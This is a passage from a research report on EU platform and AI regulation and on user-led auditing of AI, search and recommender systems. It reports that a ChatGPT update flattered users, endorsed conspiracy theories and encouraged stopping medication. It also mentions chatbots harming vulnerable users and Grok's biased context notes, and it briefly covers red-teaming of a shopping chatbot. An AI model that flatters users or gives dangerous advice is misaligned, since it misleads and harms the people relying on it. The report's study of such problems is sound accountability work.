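| Can he report a source as illegal? | Yes, if the page breaks the law | There is no page to report |
| Do OpenAI's duties for the model apply? | Yes | Yes |

The man can do little himself under either law. OpenAI has a form for reporting illegal content, but wrong medical advice is usually legal. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company closes a report without further action if the content breaks neither the law nor its terms. It also has a complaints system for "certain moderation decisions", but OpenAI made no such decision here. Brandstätter (2025) reports in *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested the reporting system in 2025 and found it fell short of basic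 expectations.

He can also complain to the AI Office, which may use its powers in response even before it opens an investigation. His complaint could lead to a safer chatbot but not to compensation, which he would have to seek in court. Because he was injured, the EU's new product liability rules may suit his case better than either the AI Act or the DSA.

### Chatbots and conversations that neither law fully covers

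It is harder to tell which law covers emotional dependence on a chatbot than which covers bad medical advice. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that the DSA's strongest duties miss risks from the chatbot itself, including emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said the AI Act's guidance on the most capable models focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights. Both laws could therefore fail to protect a teenager who talks to ChatGPT until 3 a.m. every night, even though the Commission has already treated similar design problems on TikTok as a DSA matter.

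Leufer also sees the designation as an opportunity for the Commission to examine ChatGPT's design. The Commission's first formal request for information should show how broadly it interprets its decision.

The DSA requires risk assessments and audits only for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a smaller chatbot needs neither, even if many of its users are children. Whether a chatbot reaches that threshold also depends on which users the company counts. OpenAI counts users of ChatGPT's search function, while Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, because it triggers searches automatically. Under OpenAI's method, a chatbot with 80 million users could stay below the threshold if only half of them triggered a search.

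A companion app that neither searches the web nor publishes what its users create would be neither a search engine nor a platform under the Digital Services Act, however many users it has. It could still cause serious harm. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a US lawsuit which alleges that the chatbot service Character.AI played a direct role in a 14-year-old boy's suicide. The AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's age apply to companies of any size, but a regulator would have to show that the system distorted someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, which is much harder than asking a company for its risk assessment.

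Where people use a chatbot can also change which rules apply. X must consider the use of Grok on its platform in its DSA risk assessment. A separate app running the same model would need its own DSA designation for that duty to apply.

### Writing tools that shift opinion

Some AI tools may influence public debate without anyone intending it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve human-written texts on contested topics or turn them into posts, while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to push the texts in a particular direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

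The researchers then modelled what happens when many people use such a tool. In the model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the AI-altered posts they see from others. Suppose opinions range from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and start at an average of 0.4. The AI moves every post a fifth of the way towards 0.6, which initially shifts the average post by 0.04. If everyone gives 30% weight to their original view and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually rises by about 0.064, or 1.6 times the initial shift.

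In simulations on a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial one. The simulations rely on a model of how people influence each other, so they do not show that real opinions have moved this much.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a post. They ran X's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's statements supported the post's stance 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion rights than when it supported them. The researchers traced this bias to an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The sample was small and another AI model classified the statements, but X could easily repeat the test with more posts.

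The AI Act treats systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, but a tool intended to improve someone's writing doesn't qualify. The Act's disclosure duty for AI-written text would rarely apply either. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the DSA is also inadequate. That seems too pessimistic for tools inside very large platforms, because Article 34 of the DSA covers negative effects on civic discourse and freedom of expression. X would find it hard to justify ignoring a measured bias that it could remove by deleting one line. The gap is much clearer when the same tool is in a word processor, which has no DSA duties no matter how many people use it to write their posts.

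### What OpenAI has published, and what comes next

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page listed DSA transparency reports for 2024 and 2025, but no risk assessment or audit, neither of which was due yet. The report for 2025 covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora, as well as search. OpenAI would therefore look inconsistent if it left ordinary conversations out of its risk assessment.

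OpenAI's first risk assessment is due at the end of December 2026, and its first audit report about a year later if the audit follows the timetable of the first 19 services. OpenAI has to publish both around the end of March 2028, almost three and a half years after people began using ChatGPT's search function.

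## What do small groups of users find when they audit a system?

Small groups of users often notice problems that a system's makers never tested for. But they can also miss visible faults, and they can rarely tell how common a problem is. Most of the evidence comes from workshops with about 20 people, so it shows what can happen in a participatory audit better than what usually happens.

Rezk and colleagues argue that the AI Act and the DSA increasingly emphasize continuing risk assessment and accountability to users, and that participatory audit workshops could tie these duties to how people actually use a system. They tried this with 21 people, who audited a search engine.

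### Two ways to rank the same pages

The researchers held three workshops of two and a half hours each in Glasgow in November and December 2025, with four, nine and eight participants. As a warm-up, participants checked TikTok's explanations of its recommender system against Article 27 of the DSA. They then wrote down what mattered to them in search results, most often relevance, lack of bias and accuracy, and these criteria became the standards for the audit.

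Next they used a search engine that the researchers had built on a copy of English Wikipedia. It could rank pages with either BM25 or MonoT5. BM25 matches words, so a search for "famous doctor" favours pages that contain those words, even if they are about something else. MonoT5 is a neural network that reorders BM25's top 100 pages by meaning, so it can move a page about a famous doctor to the top.

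The researchers scored both rankers with two standard measures, NDCG and MAP. NDCG is higher when relevant pages are nearer the top, with a maximum of 1. If only one page is relevant, a ranker scores 1 for putting it first and 0.5 for putting it third. MAP is calculated by finding the share of results that are relevant down to each relevant page, then averaging those shares. If the only relevant pages are first and fourth, the shares are 100% and 50%, so the score is 0.75.

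| Search | Measure | BM25 | MonoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "famous doctor" | NDCG | 0.09 | 1 |
| "famous doctor" | MAP | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| "Tylenol" | NDCG | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| "Tylenol" | MAP | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The scores depend on one researcher's judgement of which pages were relevant, but the gap for "famous doctor" is so large that a second judge would probably have agreed about which ranker was better.

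### What the relevance scores left out

Participants also preferred MonoT5's results for the query "famous doctor", but they saw a problem that its perfect NDCG score did not reflect. One wrote "All dead? All men?" on a sticky note and added that most of the doctors were European. Another wanted to know how the system measured fame. Relevance scores cannot reveal this skew because every famous doctor counts as relevant, so ten dead European men would score as well as ten doctors from ten countries.

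This shows a real gap in the scores, but it is weaker evidence that experts would have missed the problem. Experts also have fairness measures, such as how much exposure a ranking gives to different groups, and the researchers did not report any for these searches. The Wikipedia copy itself came from a research competition on fair ranking. An expert using one of those measures might well have found the same skew.

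Before the main tasks, the facilitators showed participants a live Wikipedia search for "chemist", partly to draw their attention to the lack of women and ethnic diversity in the results. When participants wrote down their standards, the instructions suggested that they consider fairness, unbiased ranking, accuracy, transparency and relevance, so it is not very surprising that their answers were similar across the three workshops.

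The participants' most distinctive contribution was their judgement about why the skew mattered, which could not be inferred from an exposure score alone. They connected the skew to stereotypes and to whose achievements people learn about.

### The planted result

In the last task, participants searched for "Tylenol", an American brand of paracetamol, and saw five results. One was a biography of Helen Keaney that normally ranked 17th. The researchers had moved it into the top five by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and snippet. Adding these words can raise a page's score because MonoT5 scores each page using a short template that contains similar words.

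Participants knew they were auditing the system and had instructions to read all five snippets carefully. Most still accepted the results as genuine. They became suspicious only after facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. One participant then noticed that Tylenol appeared twice in the biography snippet's list of brands. Another wondered whether Keaney had staged a stunt to attract advertisers.

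Rezk and colleagues think participants trusted MonoT5 because of its earlier success, and that this trust made them less critical. Participants treated BM25's poor results as the mechanical mistakes of a simple tool. When MonoT5 gave sensible results, they criticised the mix of biographies but rarely questioned whether the ranking itself worked.

Trust is a plausible explanation, but the workshops could not test it because everyone used BM25 before MonoT5 and nobody saw a tampered BM25 result. Participants may have missed the biography because they were tired or knew little about an American brand. Rezk and colleagues also do not report how many people noticed it unprompted. A better test would show everyone the same five results but tell half the participants that a simple keyword search had produced the list. If trust is the cause, that half should find the planted page more often.

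The result is still a warning to organisers of such audits, because a group that reports no problems may have missed them. Organisers could plant several known faults and count how many the group finds. If participants find two out of ten, a report of no other problems is weak evidence that the system has none.

### Four kinds of harm, and a way to respond

At the end of each workshop, participants discussed what search engines do to people and society. Rezk and colleagues sorted their concerns into four groups:

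| Kind of harm | What it affects | Examples from participants |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | What people know and believe | Misinformation, misplaced trust, the effort of checking sources |
| Representational | Who appears in the results | Missing minority views, results that are all alike |
| Infrastructural | How the system works and who controls it | Unknown sources, manipulation, no way to challenge results |
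| Downstream social | What happens in society later | Political polarisation, stronger stereotypes |

Participants could see some of these harms on the screen, such as results that were all alike. They could not see political polarisation in two and a half hours, so they listed it because of what they already believed about search engines. The list is a good source of questions to investigate, but it does not show that this search engine caused all of these harms.

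Participants also wanted to act on the problems they found. In the third task, they could switch between the two rankers, see where articles came from, filter the results and turn on an "auto-fairness" function. These controls helped people recognise bias, but often seemed to come too late to fix it. One participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

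The participant had a point, because MonoT5 reorders only the 100 pages that BM25 has already chosen. If BM25 leaves out pages about a famous Nigerian surgeon, filtering those 100 pages cannot add them. Participants asked to know more about the collection of pages, to adjust the ranking, and to report harmful or irrelevant results. Rezk and colleagues warn that transparency without a way to respond can create "an illusion of accountability". The DSA's right to appeal does not cover how a search engine ranks pages.

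### Patients, parents and teachers

The Glasgow participants audited a search engine as its users. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) also involved people whom a system's predictions might affect. The study brought together 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents without AI expertise, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026).

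Participants examined two tools. NHS Scotland uses the first, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, the School Attachment Monitor, is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. Participants had to identify each tool's possible effects, suggest how to measure them, and propose tools that would help future auditors.

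Di Campli San Vito and colleagues report that participants named effects missing from existing lists of AI risks and harms. Fringi told the University of Glasgow that some of these issues did not seem to have occurred to the tools' developers. Participants also wanted to record benefits, and felt constrained by having to mark each aspect as a pass or a fail. They suggested a third option for effects that fit neither.

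Participants found measurement much harder and felt daunted by it, though step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures helped. Some of the difficulty may come from limited access to data, which better training would not fix. For example, a patient representative might fear that doctors will hesitate to offer surgery to people with a high SPARRA score. Checking this would mean comparing patients with similar health but different scores, which requires access to NHS records.

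The study is more useful for designing participatory audits than for judging either tool, because the researchers were looking mainly for the kinds of support that auditors need, and naming a possible effect does not establish that it happens. The study and the search workshops also come from the same project, PHAWM, so they are not independent evidence that the method works. Di Campli San Vito (2025) describes PHAWM as a group of seven universities with 25 partner organisations, including Public Health Scotland and Fujitsu. In February 2026 the project released a free tool for assessing AI, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026).

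### How user-led auditing developed

Users were testing algorithms long before researchers organised workshops for them to do so. In 2020, Twitter users posted photographs to see whose face the site's automatic cropping would keep, and many concluded that it favoured white people. The following year, Twitter invited the public to look for bias in the algorithm and offered prizes. That same year, Hong Shen and colleagues described this kind of testing as "everyday algorithm auditing", in which people notice harmful behaviour while using a system and then investigate it together.

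Researchers then began to study how users audit systems and to build tools to help them. In 2022, Alicia DeVrio and colleagues asked people to search Google Images for words such as "librarian" and "thug", and then to look for other harmful results. Participants' experiences of prejudice influenced what they searched for and how they interpreted the images. Michelle Lam and colleagues built IndieLabel, which lets a person audit software that detects toxic comments. The person labels a few comments, and the tool predicts how they would label the rest by comparing their labels with other people's. It can then show where the software's labels differ from the person's predicted labels across thousands of comments.

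WeAudit, published in 2025, extended the approach to image generators. Users try different prompts, inspect the images, think about possible harms and write a report, while other users discuss and check their findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a field study lasting several weeks, users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and professionals who work on AI products found the reports useful. Four of that paper's eight authors had also worked on WeAudit, so its assessment is not independent. A developer can also find a report useful without changing the product.

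Getting companies to act has often been difficult. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that most of the research consists of small case studies, and that researchers have struggled to combine users' feedback and turn it into changes.

### Do users and experts reach the same conclusions?

The closest comparison is a two-week workshop that Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues ran in the United States in the summer of 2024 and describe in *Learning AI Auditing*. Fourteen teenagers, aged 14 and 15, audited the image model behind Effect House, the program people use to make TikTok filters. The model alters a photograph according to a written prompt.

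One boy noticed that the prompt "basketball player" made the woman in a photograph look black, while "tennis player" made her look white. The group then decided to test whether the model reinforced stereotypes about race and gender. The teenagers chose 25 occupations and tried each with four prompts and 12 photographs, for a total of 1,200 tests. Small groups analysed 13 of the occupations, and three researchers later analysed all 1,200 images.

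| What the images showed | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Rappers who looked masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Rappers with facial hair | 95% | 100% |
| Carpenters who looked like men | 91.7% | 94% |
| Fast food workers who looked feminine | 80% | 75% |
| Priests who looked like men | 100% | 83% |

Each occupation had 48 images, so the gap for carpenters may be a single picture. The gap for priests is eight pictures, which is harder to dismiss, although both groups found a large majority of men. The fast food figures are less comparable because the teenagers reported theirs for only one of the four prompts.

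The researchers' numbers are also an imperfect standard. They first tried to judge changes in skin tone and whether the model had exaggerated a person's gender, but they agreed on only about half of the images. They replaced both categories with simpler ones, on which they agreed more than 80% of the time. Some of the teenagers also thought of using simpler criteria. One girl suggested counting wrinkles and grey hair because people could disagree about who looked "older".

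The teenagers' biggest contribution was to look at age, which was not part of the original hypothesis. Five of the six groups reported on it. When Morales-Navarro and colleagues followed this up, they found the model had changed signs of age in 47% of the images, compared with 13% for apparent race. Without the teenagers, the researchers might have measured race and gender and missed this more frequent change. They knew of no earlier audit of bias in images that had examined age.

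However, the researchers and teenagers did not work independently. The researchers supplied the photographs, led the sessions and analysed the teenagers' data along the lines the teenagers had chosen. The comparison shows that teenagers can reach sound conclusions with help, but it does not show what experts would have found on their own.

None of these studies had users and experts audit the same system separately. Researchers could do this by giving a team of users and a team of experts the same system and the same number of hours, then having a third team verify every reported problem. They could then count the problems found only by users, only by experts, and by both. For now, the common claim that users find what experts miss rests mostly on particular examples. Some are convincing, but we can't tell from them how much users miss that experts would have caught.

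### AI assistants for human auditors

Small groups cannot test much by hand, so researchers have begun giving them AI assistants. Park and colleagues had 71 auditors from one university course test a shopping chatbot with and without AI help. The assistants suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, and the auditors decided what to submit.

With this help, the average share of attempts that made the chatbot fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Auditors also tried a wider range of attacks, although the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary shoppers encounter a failure, because the auditors were trying to cause one.

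The auditors often accepted the assistants' verdicts and draft reports with few changes. People in the search workshops also trusted a ranker that seemed competent, but here the auditors trusted the tool meant to help them find faults. If the assistant labels a dangerous answer about mushrooms as harmless, an auditor who relies on it may do the same. AI help could therefore give companies many more reports without adding as much human judgement as the number of auditors suggests.

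The researchers also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI. The interviewees wanted to know which parts of the system the auditors had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the fault. They also wanted to test the AI assistants themselves. These requests are reasonable because a company cannot confirm that it has fixed a failure it cannot reproduce.

### Finding a harm and measuring how common it is

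One person can be enough to discover a new kind of harm, but measuring how common it is requires many tests. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 10% of the people who ask it about medicines. If 21 people each ask once, the chance that at least one gets a dangerous answer is 89%. If the problem affects only 1% of people, the chance falls to 19%, so a group this size would probably miss it.

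A small group also gives only a very rough estimate of how many users get a dangerous answer. If three of the 21 people get one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 36%. Even that range assumes the group is a random sample of users, and workshop volunteers are not a random sample.

In the search workshops, all 21 participants saw the same results for the same searches, so they provided 21 opinions about a few lists rather than 21 separate tests of the search engine. Their discussion can help decide whether a list of mostly European men is a problem. But somebody would have to run hundreds of searches to find out how often the search engine produces such lists.

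The teenagers' workshop shows how the two tasks can fit together. In the first week, most pairs ran about 30 tests, too few for firm conclusions. In the second week, the group pooled its work and produced enough images to measure patterns. The teenagers raised the question about age, and the researchers investigated it across the full set. The same approach could work for the CV tool that gives low rankings to applicants with career breaks. Parents could suggest testing the effect of a career break, and the software company could then measure it across all its customers.

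In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge 13 systems that governments use to make decisions, and found a gap between recognising that a system was biased and treating the bias as a priority. A list of problems that users have noticed therefore doesn't show which ones they want fixed first.

### Who takes part, and who chooses the questions

Recruitment strongly influences what an audit finds. Rezk and colleagues advertised through posters and mailing lists at their university and paid each participant £40. They chose 21 of 32 applicants to balance ages and backgrounds, but 17 of the 21 were under 35, and many were students or researchers. Applicants had to express an interest in the topic, so someone who uses a search engine every day but never thinks about how it works would have been unlikely to apply.

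Other studies recruited people with more relevant experience. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes four workshops with 22 teachers in Hawai‘i, who helped design tools for auditing how AI represents local culture. A teacher there may recognise a false account of a Hawaiian tradition that a student in Glasgow would accept. But 22 teachers cannot speak for everyone in Hawai‘i, and some people harmed by a system may not have time to attend a workshop.

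This research also more often involves people who use a system's decisions than people the decisions are about. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of participatory AI projects, lists 24 papers that involved the first group and 14 that involved the second. In recruitment, the first group would include managers who use a CV tool, and the second would include the applicants it ranked at the bottom.

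Facilitators face a difficult choice about how much to help. Without help, most participants in the search workshops missed the planted biography, and the people who examined SPARRA and the School Attachment Monitor struggled to find ways of measuring effects. But each hint makes it harder to know which findings are the participants' own. Even in the teenagers' fairly open workshop, a researcher combined their ideas into the final hypothesis and suggested that one girl count the changes she saw. Organisers could reduce the problem by asking everyone to write down what they see before the first hint and publishing those answers separately from later ones.

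The choice of tasks matters just as much. Rezk and colleagues chose all the searches, which let them compare the rankers fairly and plant a known fault, but participants were then judging answers to questions they may never have asked. The teenagers chose which occupations to test, including nail technician and rapper, which the researchers had not seen in earlier expert audits. One boy reran some tests at a stronger setting and found gender changes that had not appeared at the default.

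Audits can miss harms that depend on a person's history with a system, even when participants choose their own tasks. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits, including those led by users, can overlook harms that arise from how people interact with personalised AI tools. For example, a woman who has talked to a chatbot about her divorce for six months may get a different answer than other people would get to the same question. Auditors would need to see her earlier conversations to understand that answer, and she may not want to share them with strangers.

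## What can large numbers of users show about a service in daily use?

Large numbers of users can show what a service delivers to different people over weeks or months, which a workshop of 20 people cannot do. Users can hand over records of what they saw, report bad experiences individually, or send their reports to a system that searches them for patterns. But results from many participants may still be unsound, because people who volunteer often differ from people who don't.

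### Donated records

In a data donation, users give researchers a record of what a service showed them. EU privacy law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so a TikTok user can ask for a file that includes a list of the videos she has watched. In many projects, a program on her device picks out the parts the researchers need, and she uploads only those. She can instead install a browser extension that records posts as they appear on the screen. The extension can capture posts she scrolled past, but it usually doesn't record what she sees in phone apps.

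Both kinds of record are more reliable than memory. Researchers can check the files for duplicates and missing days, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a file is complete because the platform compiles it. The record also shows what someone saw but not why the recommender system chose it.

Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, 681 TikTok users donated their "For You" feeds and stated their voting preferences, according to DIZH (2025), a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. The researchers recruited donors through media coverage and offered them rapid feedback, as the academic blog Snurb (2025) describes. The Stuttgarter Zeitung, one of the project's media partners, reports that only 3.7% of the videos in the average feed had a political hashtag. People mostly saw political videos close to their own views, but every group of voters also saw some videos from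 every other party.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-governmental organisation, got a very different figure in the same campaign. Its five test users scrolled through TikTok and Instagram for 30 minutes a day from 17 to 21 February, which gave a sample of 1,000 videos. On TikTok, 50.7% of the videos contained political content, compared with 36.6% on Instagram. Both TikTok figures can be right, because a hashtag count misses political videos without a hashtag, and test users who engage with party content, as at least one of these did, will be shown more of it. The donated data is a better guide to ordinary feeds than the test users' videos, which better reflect what TikTok offers someone already interested in politics.

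Most of the 681 donors said they had voted for the Greens or the Left, so they do not represent German TikTok users. Collecting more donations in the same way would not fix this. Suppose left-wing posts make up 60% of the political videos that left-wing voters see and 20% of those that everyone else sees. If left-wing voters are a quarter of all users, the average for all users is 30%. If they are 70% of the donors, the donors' average will be 48%, whether there are 700 donors or 70,000. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of all users, but only if they know those shares and the donors in each group are typical of it.

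### From complaints to controlled tests

Researchers can also use users' complaints to decide what to test. TikTok users have long complained that pressing "Not Interested" does not stop similar videos from coming back. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) investigated this complaint on TikTok's mobile app using scripted accounts. Researchers control these accounts completely, so they can make two accounts behave identically except that one presses the button. Any difference between the two feeds then probably comes from the button. The study notes that a measurable change may still be smaller than users expect.

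The official DSA audits looked at such controls much less closely. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram checked that people could find and change the setting for their recommender system, while YouTube's auditor also compared the recommendations before and after a change. Solarova and colleagues object that these audits overlook how users experience the controls.

In Romania, the digital rights group ApTI examined how Facebook, Instagram and TikTok distributed political content during the 2025 presidential election. It checked whether the platforms respected users' choices, electoral law and the rules on protecting minors. ApTI found cases where they did not comply with national electoral law or with EU rules such as the DSA, according to EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026). Regulators do not have to accept these findings, which come from a campaign group.

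### Two projects from before the DSA

The best-known crowdsourced audit used RegretsReporter, a browser extension from Mozilla. From July 2020 to May 2021, 37,380 volunteers used the extension and submitted 3,362 reports of YouTube videos they regretted watching, so fewer than one in ten volunteers reported anything.

YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, but that figure alone shows very little, because YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for about 70% of viewing time. Mozilla had better evidence in its finding that people were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. Research assistants also reviewed the reported videos and judged that about 12% broke YouTube's rules or should not have been recommended. The regret rate was 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language.

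Mozilla's second study, in 2022, was closer to an experiment. The extension gave 22,722 participants a button for rejecting videos. Pressing it sent YouTube a different signal, or none, depending on the participant's group. Researchers then compared later recommendations with the rejected videos. The "Not interested" signal prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* notes that YouTube responded publicly to the first study but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

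AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and campaign group, ran a similar project on Instagram from 2020, with about 1,500 volunteers who installed its browser add-on. In an early analysis with 26 volunteers, pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, or of bare-chested men, appeared in 21% of posts by the creators they followed but in 30% of the posts by those creators that Instagram showed them. The comparison is useful because it includes posts that Instagram did not show. But 26 people are too few to represent Instagram's users, and Facebook, which owned Instagram, disputed the method.

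In 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Facebook's terms of service, and that the add-on collected data about people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that the add-on recorded only what Instagram showed to volunteers, but it ended the project that July because it feared a lawsuit. Facebook denied planning to sue.

X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The DSA now requires very large services to give eligible researchers access to public data, and the Commission fined X partly for obstructing this access. But a personalised feed is not public data, so a project like AlgorithmWatch's would still need volunteers, and the DSA does not expressly protect browser add-ons.

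### When a complaint gets noticed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them, agreed with conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update by 29 April. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* suggests that likes and reposts on X helped because they gave a rough count of the people who had the same problem.

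Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed severe "spiritual delusions" after long conversations with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these reports, but no comparable public response followed. The problem was harder to fix because no single update had caused it, and it was harder to show in a funny screenshot. Social media is therefore a poor way to learn about faults that affect few people or develop over months.

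A formal complaints system can also miss a pattern if it handles each complaint separately. The DSA's appeals have this weakness, as does the complaints system of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards complaints about banks to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the bureau's database, but the paper reports no known enforcement or legislation that resulted from insights in it.

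### Aggregated individual reporting

Jessica Dai and three colleagues proposed aggregated individual reporting in that paper, which first appeared in June 2025. It has three parts:

1. People report specific experiences with a particular system.
2. The organisation that runs the scheme combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
3. It decides in advance which patterns would lead to action, such as withdrawing an update or starting an investigation.

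The researchers' main model is VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. A single report of a fever after a vaccination proves little, so officials look for side effects that people report unusually often. Aviation and medicine have similar systems for reporting errors and near misses. The researchers know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI. Their closest example is in a hospital system, where clinicians report mistakes by an AI tool that writes notes of medical appointments.

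Three kinds of organisation could run such a scheme. The developer knows when it changed the system and can repair it, but it can also hide the results. A customer, such as the hospital, can change how its staff use the tool and press the developer to improve it. A charity or regulator is more independent, but usually knows little beyond what people report.

### How reports can reveal unequal harm

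*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for testing whether a system harms some groups more than others. The method compares a group's share of reports about the system with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. Suppose a union collects reports from people rejected by a CV tool. If applicants with a career break make up 10% of all applicants but file 25% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5.

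That could mean that the tool harms them more often, or just that they complain more readily. The researchers therefore set a limit on the second explanation:

relative risk ≥ β / b

Relative risk is how often the group suffers harm compared with the average applicant. β is the over-representation, and b is the largest factor by which the group's reports per case of harm could exceed the average. If b is 1.25, applicants with career breaks suffer harm at least twice as often as average. If b is 2.5, the reports do not show any extra harm.

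Reports also arrive one at a time, and if the union checks the figures after each one, chance alone may eventually produce an alarming result. One of the researchers' tests avoids this by treating the evidence as a bet. For example, a bettor starts with €1 and bets that a group making up 10% of applicants sends more than 20% of the reports. Each report from the group might raise the stake by 40%, and each report from anyone else might lower it by 10%. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, these changes cancel out on average, so a large win is unlikely.

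The more groups the union watches, the larger the win it must require before raising an alarm. With 29 groups and an accepted 10% chance of any false alarm, the union raises the alarm when a stake reaches €290. If half of the reports come from the group, reaching that amount would typically take about 50 reports. The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

### Vaccines and mortgages

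The researchers first tried the method on old VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They set the betting test to look for groups that sent more than twice their expected share of reports. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were at particular risk.

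The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also lacked vaccination figures for each combination of age and sex, so they estimated them by multiplying the separate shares for age and sex.

The second case used 2019 US mortgage data for three of the largest lenders. Applicants counted as harmed if a lender refused them even though their debts were low compared with their income. No reports existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. They looked for unequal harm across 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 runs.

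| Who reports | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | How often the flagged group suffers harm, compared with average | Reports needed at β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times | 16,425 |
| All refused applicants | 519 | 1.65 times | 9,977 |
| Mostly refused applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 times | 4,629 |

The alarm came soonest when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm, so a fast alarm does not mean the problem is serious. A quicker but less cautious test did worse. At β = 1.6, with mostly weak applicants reporting, the groups it flagged suffered harm only 5% more often than average. Even a correct alarm would not prove discrimination, because a bank may have other reasons to refuse someone with low debts, but it would give an investigator a good reason to ask for the files.

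### Who reports, and who doesn't

Uneven reporting is the hardest problem for these schemes. To deal with it, Dai and colleagues assume a value for b and suggest repeating the test with a higher β. The assumed value can easily be wrong. In the mortgage simulations, the group that over-reported most did so by a factor of 1.4, 2.3 or 2.7, depending on who reported, so an organiser that assumed 1.25 would have overestimated the harm to that group.

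False reports matter less if they are rare and evenly spread, and the method can allow for some of them. A coordinated campaign is more dangerous, since 200 people could send invented complaints about a rival's product in one evening. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say that only real reporting schemes can show how people behave. They mention checking a subset of reports as one safeguard. If an organiser investigated 50 at random and found that 30 were false, it would know not to trust the alarm those reports had raised.

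The method also needs a denominator, which is the make-up of everyone who used the system or was affected by it. Health authorities know roughly who received a vaccine, but only employers and the software company know who applied for jobs through a CV tool. A union could use national statistics on job seekers instead, but warehouse applicants may be quite different from job seekers overall.

Privacy gets less attention in the two papers. The fairness test needs only the reporter's demographic group, which is much less revealing than a chat transcript. But ethnicity is sensitive data under EU law, and members of a small group may be easy to identify. An organiser could ask only for broad categories, but might miss harm to a narrower group within them.

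Even a convincing pattern has little effect unless someone acts on it. FairFare, a tool that collects drivers' records of what ride-hailing companies pay them, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. UberCheats, an earlier browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists. Many outside audits depend on grants from foundations, so they may end before the problems they study are fixed.

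### The legal route to platform data

Platforms already hold the totals needed to calculate rates, which volunteers don't have. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request data from very large services, both only for research on systemic risks as the DSA uses the term.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Vetted access, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Public posts and their view counts | Internal test results or reports from users |
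| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Where they apply | To the platform | To a national Digital Services Coordinator |
| Who decides first | The platform | The coordinator in the platform's home country |

Both groups must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need (European Commission, 2025). Vetted researchers must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

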